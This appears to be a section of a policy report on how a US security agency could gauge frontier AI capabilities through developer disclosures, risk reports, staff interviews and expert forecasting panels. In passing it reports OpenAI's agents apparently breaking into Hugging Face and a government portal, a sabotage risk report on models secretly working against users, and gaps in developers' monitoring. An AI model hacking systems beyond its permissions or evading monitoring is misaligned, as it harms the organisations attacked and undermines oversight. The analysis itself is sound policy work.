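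"Cannot rule out" describes the tests as well as the model, since a company with very poor tests could never rule anything out. OpenAI's next steps made the statement more convincing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. A company would be unlikely to take such disruptive measures over a model it privately thought ordinary. A reader could have concluded on 7 August that Astra was very probably a better hacker than its predecessors, and that Critical was a real possibility. The announcement did not give enough information to judge whether Critical was more likely than not.

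On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. That is close to an admission, though claiming to have built a model with exceptional hacking ability also has some value as advertising. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding unknown flaws across many critical systems or by inventing new kinds of attack, and defenders would prepare differently for each. A reader who knows only that Astra is Critical doesn't know whether it can do the first, the second or both.

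OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. Someone who had read only the framework could not tell whether OpenAI had already done so, and might have expected it not to release the model.

The August announcement was probably the most valuable document in the series for the NSA, because it was about an unreleased model and came 27 days before the release began. But OpenAI chose when to publish it, so an agency limited to public documents would have learned about Astra at the same time as everyone else, including foreign intelligence services.

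### When the company rewrites its promises

Frameworks are company policies, and companies revise them. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. In the older policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

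Suppose an official read version 2.2 in January and wrote in a briefing that Anthropic would stop training if its safeguards fell short. By March the briefing would have been wrong, even if it quoted that version accurately and Anthropic's models had not changed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that readers should treat the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks its most important promises are procedural. Anthropic will publish risk reports every three to six months and maintain a public "roadmap" of its safety plans, and several people and bodies, including the chief executive and the board, can veto big advances in capability. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz finds this odd because Anthropic could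 hold itself to the stricter list.

There is a case for keeping these policies flexible, because nobody writing one in 2023 could have known what the models of 2026 would be like. A company that pauses alone may also let a less careful one take the lead. A similar clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A reader trying to predict OpenAI's behavior therefore has to watch its competitors as well.

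Calvin criticizes Anthropic for the rewrite. He also objects that the company has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing real sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. This is a decent reply, and an agency could likewise look at what a company gave up to follow its policy last year, which is better evidence of what it will do next year than the policy's wording.

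Revisions can also interrupt a series of measurements. In April 2025 OpenAI split up its old category of model autonomy, dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", and moved persuasion out of the framework. Its persuasion ratings therefore stop there, regardless of whether later models became more persuasive. An analyst would benefit from keeping every version and comparing them line by line, because a deleted promise may be one the company found too hard to keep.

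### One risk report in two versions

Anthropic's August risk report provides some of the best evidence of how much public documents leave out, because Anthropic also wrote a private version and let METR read both.

The passage is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether the speedup was above or below twofold therefore had practical consequences.

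According to the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), who quotes both versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

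If Brinsa's quotations are accurate, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubt. Suppose Anthropic privately thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. "Not yet" would still be its best guess, but an official who read only the public version might reasonably have put the chance at 5% or 10%. And 1.97 differs from 2 by only 1.5%, which is surely a smaller difference than anyone can measure in the speed of research.

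METR was blunter about the public report as a whole, writing that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's judgment that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold is consistent with this criticism. But METR wrote its review during a longer study inside the company, with a large amount of other non-public data, so the private report alone might not have led it to the same view.

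METR found the argument in the February risk report inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. That evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Someone who read only the February report would have had a true conclusion without good reason to believe it.

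METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, and published both an original and an updated version of its own assessment. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and METR's review of it both went through several revisions. METR received drafts with and without redactions, followed up on the arguments, and obtained more non-public evidence, partly in writing and partly in conversation. In practice, a good document review involves many requests for further documents.

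In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. They used only the internal version and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. This review is probably the closest published equivalent to what the House bill asked of the NSA, if a developer agreed to share its internal text. Reviewers with this access can find gaps in an argument and places where the public wording is too confident, but they can't tell whether the company left something out of both the internal and public versions.

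The private version of a developer's report can at least be fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an unredacted report on the chance that Opus 4.6 would secretly work against its users or Anthropic. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts would have benefited from more analysis.

### Why developers hold back detail

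Developers give several reasons for publishing less than they know. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic gave METR much the same reason for its November redactions as its co-founder McCandlish gave in public: the details could help rivals go faster. Anthropic also left specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public August report, to keep them out of search engines and the text used to train future models. This last reason is easy to sympathize with, since a model that had read about the gaps in its own monitoring might be able to use them.

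McCandlish conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder for others to check and called the decision a tradeoff. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood under its scaling policy.

Most of these reasons for keeping material from the public and from rivals apply much less to an agency that already handles secrets. The NSA would not train a competing model on Anthropic's files, and it has more practice than most organizations at keeping documents secret. A company might still worry about leaks, or about what another part of the government would do with the information. An agency therefore has good grounds to ask for the private version, and the test records behind it, whenever it knows one exists. The Senate's narrower 2025 wording would have required the NSA to review only the version in which Anthropic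 wrote "not yet".

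## Interviewing developers' staff

An official who had read only Anthropic's "not yet" could have asked one of its researchers how sure the company was. The researcher might have refused to answer, but asking is the quickest way to find out whether a company's doubt is slight or serious.

Employees also know things that nobody has written down. An engineer may have watched a model solve a problem yesterday that it could not solve a month ago. Wasil and colleagues raised this concern in 2024. A presidential order, since revoked, then required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to report an alarming ability that researchers noticed during ordinary development work.

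Interviews are also good for uncovering disagreement. In Wasil and colleagues' biological-weapons scenario, the company's scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will hold, and the executives side with the optimists. The company's documents might mention only that the model passed its safety tests. An official who talked to several of the scientists would probably learn about the disagreement. Outsiders tend to underestimate such splits. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected.

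Employees can also say what they expect from the next model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) recommends that companies state before training what level of capability they predict, so that others can compare the prediction with the result. An interviewer can ask an engineer for the same kind of prediction, record it with the date, and compare it with the result after training. After a few models, the agency would have some idea how far to trust that engineer's forecasts.

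### How a semi-structured interview works

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions and then follows up freely. The shared questions make answers easier to compare than those from unstructured conversations, which may each cover different topics. The follow-ups let the interviewer explore unexpected answers, which a rigid questionnaire doesn't allow.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers much like the people the NSA would want to meet. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and 11 of the researchers were current or former employees of frontier AI companies.

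The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some through published papers and conference workshops, and others by asking interviewees to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. An agency should also ask interviewees for such recommendations, because a company's own list is unlikely to include the employee whose answers would be most awkward for it.

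An agency should also interview people at different ranks. An engineer who runs the tests sees the raw results, her manager may know which tests the team repeated or dropped, and an executive knows what the company decided to do about the results. All 11 company interviewees in this study were research scientists, so the study offers little insight into what executives know.

The order of the questions matters too, because an official who opens by asking about biological weapons may not hear about other risks. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of European AI developers' views on privacy, the interviewers let each participant describe the risks in their own words before showing them a prepared list.

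Field and colleagues interviewed each person for 40 to 60 minutes. They promised anonymity, let people skip questions and gave everyone the same definitions of key terms. After a prediction, they often asked what evidence would change the person's mind. This is a good way to turn an opinion into something an agency can check. Several people answered with milestones, such as an AI system training and deploying a new model by itself. AI systems had passed some of these milestones by August 2026, according to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the study's interviewer.

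Interviewers should follow up on vague answers. One company researcher guessed that the length of tasks AI can handle might need to double another five times to reach tasks that take a person 40 hours. UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a doubling time of about seven months, which would put such tasks nearly three years away. If the doubling time were four months, they would be 20 months away. The interviewer should therefore also ask when the researcher expects AI to handle them.

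After the interviews, analysts code the transcripts, which means labeling passages by theme so they can compare them. Field and colleagues labeled 12 transcripts as mentioning competitive advantage as a reason to keep models internal. The other 13 interviewees didn't necessarily disagree, since some may not have thought of it.

Two analysts can label the same transcripts separately to see whether the labels depend on who applies them. Suppose they sort 40 answers into "worried" and "not worried", each calls 28 of them worried, and they agree on 34, or 85%. They would agree on about 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. That is decent, but the labels for six of the 40 answers still depend on the analyst. Field and colleagues could not calculate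 kappa because one author developed the codes alone, with an AI model sorting some of the answers.

Summaries can mislead even when interview responses are categorized carefully. The study's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the body of the paper, 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, and only half expected companies to keep such models internal. Both figures could be right because the categories differ slightly, but officials would get different impressions depending on which figure they saw.

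An agency has one more step available, if the developer cooperates, which is to check the answers against records:

| What an employee might say | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| "The model solved it last week." | Dated test logs, including the failed attempts |
| "We tested the version that doesn't refuse." | The model version named in the test files |
| "We expected this result." | A prediction written before training |
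| "Nobody objected." | Minutes and comments from the internal review |

### The 2024 proposal for monthly interviews

Wasil and colleagues wanted the US government to hold such interviews regularly, for example monthly. They suggested that the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) or CISA interview researchers at the top three to five developers. Wasil and four co-authors also wrote another paper about the method, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (2024).

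The officials would ask about the most impressive abilities of the company's AI, how much it was speeding up research, and which abilities were most worrying for national security. They would also ask about the company's safety plans and culture. Wasil and colleagues modeled these interviews on nuclear power and aviation, where inspectors already interview staff about safety.

They expected interviews to help in two of their three main scenarios. In one, a company's previous AI had made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. Officials who asked the same question every month would have a good chance of noticing the jump. In the biological-weapons scenario, interviews could reveal the scientists' doubts about the safeguards. For the remaining scenario, in which a foreign state steals a model's weights, they relied on traditional intelligence work,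 which makes sense because a company's researchers rarely know what a foreign spy is planning. Interviews would help the NSA more in deciding which models to guard than in catching a thief.

The program would be fairly cheap. Interviewing six people at each of five developers every month would mean 360 interviews a year. But much can change in this industry within a month. An official who interviewed staff on the first of every month would have read OpenAI's 7 August announcement about Astra more than three weeks before her next interview. She could, however, have asked staff on 1 August what they expected Astra's tests to show.

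Officials also have to act on what they hear in interviews. Wasil and colleagues worried that a junior official might hear something alarming and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who lacked the background to understand why it mattered.

Governments have since tried parts of this. The 2025 House bill would have required the NSA to interview experts, but Congress dropped the requirement. UK AISI funded *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, for which Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities. In 2025 UK AISI published findings from its own interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, most of whom thought that scaling up existing kinds of models would be enough to automate most intellectual work. Neither project involved regular interviews with developers' staff about their newest models.

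Meanwhile, the Pentagon has looked to the companies themselves for warnings. According to contracts quoted by The Intercept (2026), frontier AI companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". An agency that held confidential monthly interviews would have good reason not to disclose them, so public sources can't show whether anyone has adopted the whole proposal.

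### What eight companies told Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed AI developers in 2024 at the request of Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how companies build generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The auditors worked from June to October and also used public documents.

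The companies chosen were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, which were among the leading companies that made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 about managing AI risks. This is a sensible way to find companies willing to talk, but it leaves out those that made no promises, such as xAI.

The companies described similar routines of running standard tests, having teams of specialists examine models before release, and looking for misuse afterwards. Several said they tested whether models could hack, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or replicate autonomously. However, an expert told GAO that companies may not use the specialist teams for all their models.

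GAO did not evaluate whether any of these practices worked. A reader can conclude that several companies said they tested for biological risks, but not that the tests were any good or what the results were. (The senators had asked for a description of the industry, so this is hardly the auditors' fault.)

The interviews revealed very little about training data, the material a model learns from. An agency might want to know, for example, whether a developer had removed papers about dangerous viruses. The companies regarded such details as proprietary and disclosed nothing beyond the general information in their published documents. Many said only that the data included publicly available material from the internet. GAO also lacked detailed information about how the companies selected and filtered the data, so it could not judge whether the filtering worked.

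GAO spoke to company "representatives", whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted to hear from researchers. A representative speaks for the company and may know little beyond what is in its documents. An engineer who filtered the data would know much more but might be no freer to discuss it.

### Mistakes, secrets and shares

Experts can be badly wrong even when they are honest. One of the eight researchers in Owen's study said that a 20–50% gain in their productivity from AI over the next five years would be an extremely optimistic upper bound. About two years later, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research 1.7 times as fast, a gain of 70%. The comparison is imperfect, because the first figure describes one person's work and the second a whole company's progress, and staff estimates of productivity have their own problems. Still, the researcher seems to have been far too cautious, despite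 having no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

Asking the researcher's colleagues might not have corrected the mistake. Participants told Field and colleagues that people at similar institutions tend to think alike. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched the technology improve up close, which is a good reason to listen to them, but some participants pointed out that firm believers are more likely to join these companies. Ten interviews at one company therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions.

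Confidentiality agreements also complicate interviews. An employee who says "I can't discuss that" only when the answer is alarming reveals the answer by refusing. She can avoid this by saying it about every unreleased model, as intelligence agencies do when they routinely refuse to confirm or deny things, but then the official learns nothing. Anonymity offers limited protection, because if only five people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who described it. Whether the law would then protect that employee is a separate question.

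Many employees also own shares in their company. Skeptical participants in the study by Field and colleagues argued that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. These incentives make an admission weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, an admission raised the probability of a crossing to about 84%, because developers wrongly announced a crossing for only 5% of the models without one. If shareholding employees wrongly claimed a crossing for 30% of those models, the same admission would raise the probability to only about 46%. The official would do better to ask what the model did, on which day, and who else saw it. A particular event is harder to exaggerate than a general impression, and the agency can check whether it happened.

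Employees may also know only their own part of the company's work. Owen asked his participants to imagine an AI that could carry out an experiment changing how a model weighs different parts of its input. One thought this would automate 60% of their time and another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting months, and both could have been right about their own work.

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a dangerous ability. An official who interviews ten people at random has only about an 18% chance of meeting at least one of them, and 50 interviews raise the chance to only about 65%. She would have a much better chance if she found out who ran the relevant tests and asked to interview those people by name.

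### What OpenAI's staff did not know in 2026

Even well-chosen, candid employees can't report what nobody in the company knows. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If an official had asked OpenAI's engineers on 15 July whether their models had recently attacked another company, they would very probably have said no in good faith.

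OpenAI learned only in August of another incident, a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. Its staff could not have told an interviewer about it at the end of July, even though the company already knew about the Hugging Face incident and had good reason to look for similar cases.

The July attack shows why employees can miss so much. METR's August investigation found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them all. An official should therefore ask employees how they would find out if an agent did something it shouldn't. She could ask what the company monitors, who reads the alerts and when the system last caught something. If an engineer admits that nobody would notice for a week, the agency has learned of an important weakness in the company's monitoring, even if the engineer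 knows of no incident.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees these break-ins and similar ones at Anthropic as a reason to doubt the Pentagon's faith in the companies. She told The Intercept that the claim about their skill at forecasting risk was dubious, and questioned whether they were fit to help build guardrails at all. The incidents count against relying on staff to know what their models are doing, but they are weaker evidence that staff don't know what the models can do. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they attacked Hugging Face, and it had treated its models as High for cyber offense since February. Its engineers could have told an interviewer in early July that the agents could break into a company's network, but not that they were about to do it.

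## Expert panels and roundtables

An OpenAI engineer may know what OpenAI's models can do but probably can't say whether a working virologist would find their advice useful, or how they compare with Anthropic's unreleased models. An agency can put such questions to a group of people with different expertise. The House bill required the NSA to hold roundtables and expert panels but left the director to choose the procedure, which has a large effect on what officials learn.

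### Ways of asking a group

At a roundtable, experts talk and officials take notes. This is quick and can reveal a danger the agency had not considered. But the experts don't have to commit to an answer, and officials tend to record more of what confident speakers say.

The members of a consensus panel catch mistakes by checking one another's arguments, but they also have to negotiate a text they can all sign. Suppose half of them think AI will be able to run a whole cyberattack alone within a year, and the other half think this very unlikely. They may settle on saying that the ability "could emerge", and the agency would learn almost nothing from that.

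In structured elicitation, each expert privately gives a probability for a precisely defined event. A facilitator circulates everyone's figures and reasons, usually without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. The facilitator combines the final answers, often by taking the median. RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

In an invented example, an agency asks five experts how likely it is that a model due in six months will find serious flaws in well-defended software without human help. They answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 80%, so the median is 20%. The expert who said 80% writes that she watched a current model do most of this last week. After reading her reason, the other four raise their estimates to 35%, 40%, 50% and 60%. She lowers hers to 75%, and the new median is 50%. At a roundtable, she might have kept quiet after hearing four colleagues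 call it unlikely.

The revised answers contain more information but are less independent, because four of them now rest partly on one person's story. The agency should therefore keep both rounds of answers and check the story.

Panels can also help to interpret tests. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to consider several hypothetical test results. The participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given each result. An agency could do the same before testing a model. Officials would then find it harder to explain away an alarming score, because their own experts would already have said what it meant.

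The questions need careful wording. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, but an official who saw only the 50% figure might have thought the forecast event had happened.

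FRI itself once misworded its results. It asked experts to predict what its panel would say in 2030 about the pace of AI progress, but reported their answers as the chances of each pace. It corrected this after readers objected (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome can't show this, since an event with a 30% chance often happens. An agency needs dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, and it has to require numerical probabilities, because a word like "likely" is too vague to score.

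A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose three of ten models cross a capability threshold. A forecaster who gave every model a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help decide which models to guard. Another forecaster gave 80% to the three that crossed and 10% to the other seven. She is badly calibrated, because all of her "80%" events happened and none of her "10%" events did, but her forecasts are far more useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of this problem in judging AI forecasters, and it applies equally to people.

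The Brier score works better for this example. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.019. The same paper also criticizes Brier scores for giving too much weight to questions with a high base rate, so an agency would benefit from using more than one measure.

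### Why a bigger panel may add little

Averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if the experts err in different ways, and panel members often share some of their sources.

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, averaging the judgments of n equally reliable experts is as accurate as averaging those of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 24 is equivalent to about 3.0 independent experts and a panel of 339 to about 3.3. The limit for a panel of any size is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33. The agency would gain much more from adding one person with different information than from adding 300 more experts with similar information.

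Most experts outside the companies have never seen an unreleased model. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in 2026, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, AI was improving no faster than before. Anthropic's internal models made that position untenable. He adds that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, far below METR's eventual figure of 1.9. Fifty well-informed outsiders at a roundtable would quite possibly all have made the same mistake.

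### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a four-month tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events, exchanged reasons and revised their answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known when it was written. The participants had expected much slower progress in AI. For tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, experts had given the scores that AI achieved probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, respectively, and superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

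These four misses are less damning than they look, because a single cause would explain all of them: language models improved faster than expected. The participants were also not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The most useful finding for an agency is probably how forecasters compared with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, though many questions were about slow-moving or improbable things, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. An agency should therefore draw the trend line before it convenes a panel, and ask the panel for specific reasons to depart from it.

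In June 2025, FRI started a larger project called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On many questions, members give low, middle and high estimates, so FRI can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. The two each accounted for about half of the variation.

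The medians hide much of this disagreement. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.

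Todd, a member of the panel, checked several of its forecasts, including his own. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected faster progress than most, but AI still passed his end-of-2026 forecast of 32% a year early.

The programming forecasts were also too low, though the evidence is weaker. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problem set changes over time, and GPT-5.2 was tested on the set for the third quarter of 2025, so later models could do worse on newer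 problems. But the institute counts the best score on any set, so the result can't fall below 33%.

A reader's comment under FRI's post points out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. That is still a meaningful error, since the best models had solved only one problem each when FRI asked the question. But 15 problems are too few to show that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks.

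The forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is based on a broader set of tasks. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR runs a model on many software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 80%. Using 80% instead of 50% makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

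Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's members predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

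The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, so the horizon would reach it in about ten months even if it doubled only every seven months. Progress may slow, but anyone who defends the 2030 forecast should explain why it would.

A second survey suggests that forecasters who follow AI closely can do fairly well over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 volunteers, most of whom followed the website AI Digest through its newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the public did.

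| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts set the standard of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

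The hacking forecast was the worst of the five benchmark forecasts. Many respondents who explained their answers thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, for fear of scrutiny. They were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, so an agency should ask about the two separately.

The same forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI says this was because they underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training. So this group's forecasts were too low in two of the fields that most concern the NSA, even though the group was unusually bullish about AI.

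### Forecasts that were too high

Some people have overestimated AI progress. The volunteers predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI achieved, though faulty questions in the test may have held the scores down. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

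A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, suggests that real work might differ from METR's results because METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, involve no other AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes.

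Experts could therefore have underestimated test scores while other forecasters overestimated performance on practical work, so it is risky to correct a panel's forecast by simply raising its median. A security agency should ask about the event it fears, such as a model breaking into a defended network without help, even though that is harder to score than a benchmark. It could also ask about a related benchmark to find out within a year which experts deserve more weight.

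### Panels in government in 2026

The US government has recently sought expert advice on AI in several ways, none of which closely resembles LEAP. In June 2026, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a "rapid expert consultation" by Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), who take responsibility for the content themselves. Two of them work at universities and the third at a research firm, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. The Academies designed the format to convene experts, analyze data and weigh policy options quickly. It organizes expert judgment, which could help officials decide how to prepare for models that are better at hacking. It does not measure capability, so officials would need other evidence to know how good a given model was.

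GAO spent nearly two years developing a framework, finished in May 2026, for comparing American competitiveness in AI with that of other countries. Todd Young, a sponsor of the Senate's NSA bill, was one of the four senators who requested it. GAO interviewed and surveyed experts, held meetings with 24 participants, and had experts rank the factors that matter most. It sorted these factors into science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy. To use the framework, an analyst chooses a goal, such as influence over global technical standards, and picks indicators to compare countries.

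This is also organized judgment, and GAO states that the framework covers broad trends and does not measure changes in particular organizations' software or hardware. An analyst could follow every step correctly and still not know whether OpenAI's newest model can design malware.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has a forecasting task closer to the one in the House bill. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), directs the committee to examine technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at any mental task. The committee must also assess how far America's adversaries are pursuing such systems. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee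 on artificial general intelligence*.

Such people can act on a warning, which most academic panels can't. But Congress did not choose them for their forecasting records, and the section doesn't require them to test a model or give probabilities. Their report, due by 31 January 2027, will therefore probably also rest on its members' judgment, although they could draw on tests by others in the Pentagon. The public will get the unclassified part. Congress will have only eleven months to compare the report with events before the committee's mandate expires on 31 December 2027. A few forecasts with dates and numbers would make that comparison much easier.

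### The advisory-committee exemption

The House bill exempted the NSA's panels from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside groups that advise the executive branch. The act requires an agency to give each committee a charter, balance its members' points of view, announce its meetings and normally open them to the public. The agency must also keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. The act exempts the CIA by name, but not the NSA. The law doesn't cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, so most of the Pentagon committee's members wouldn't bring that committee under the act.

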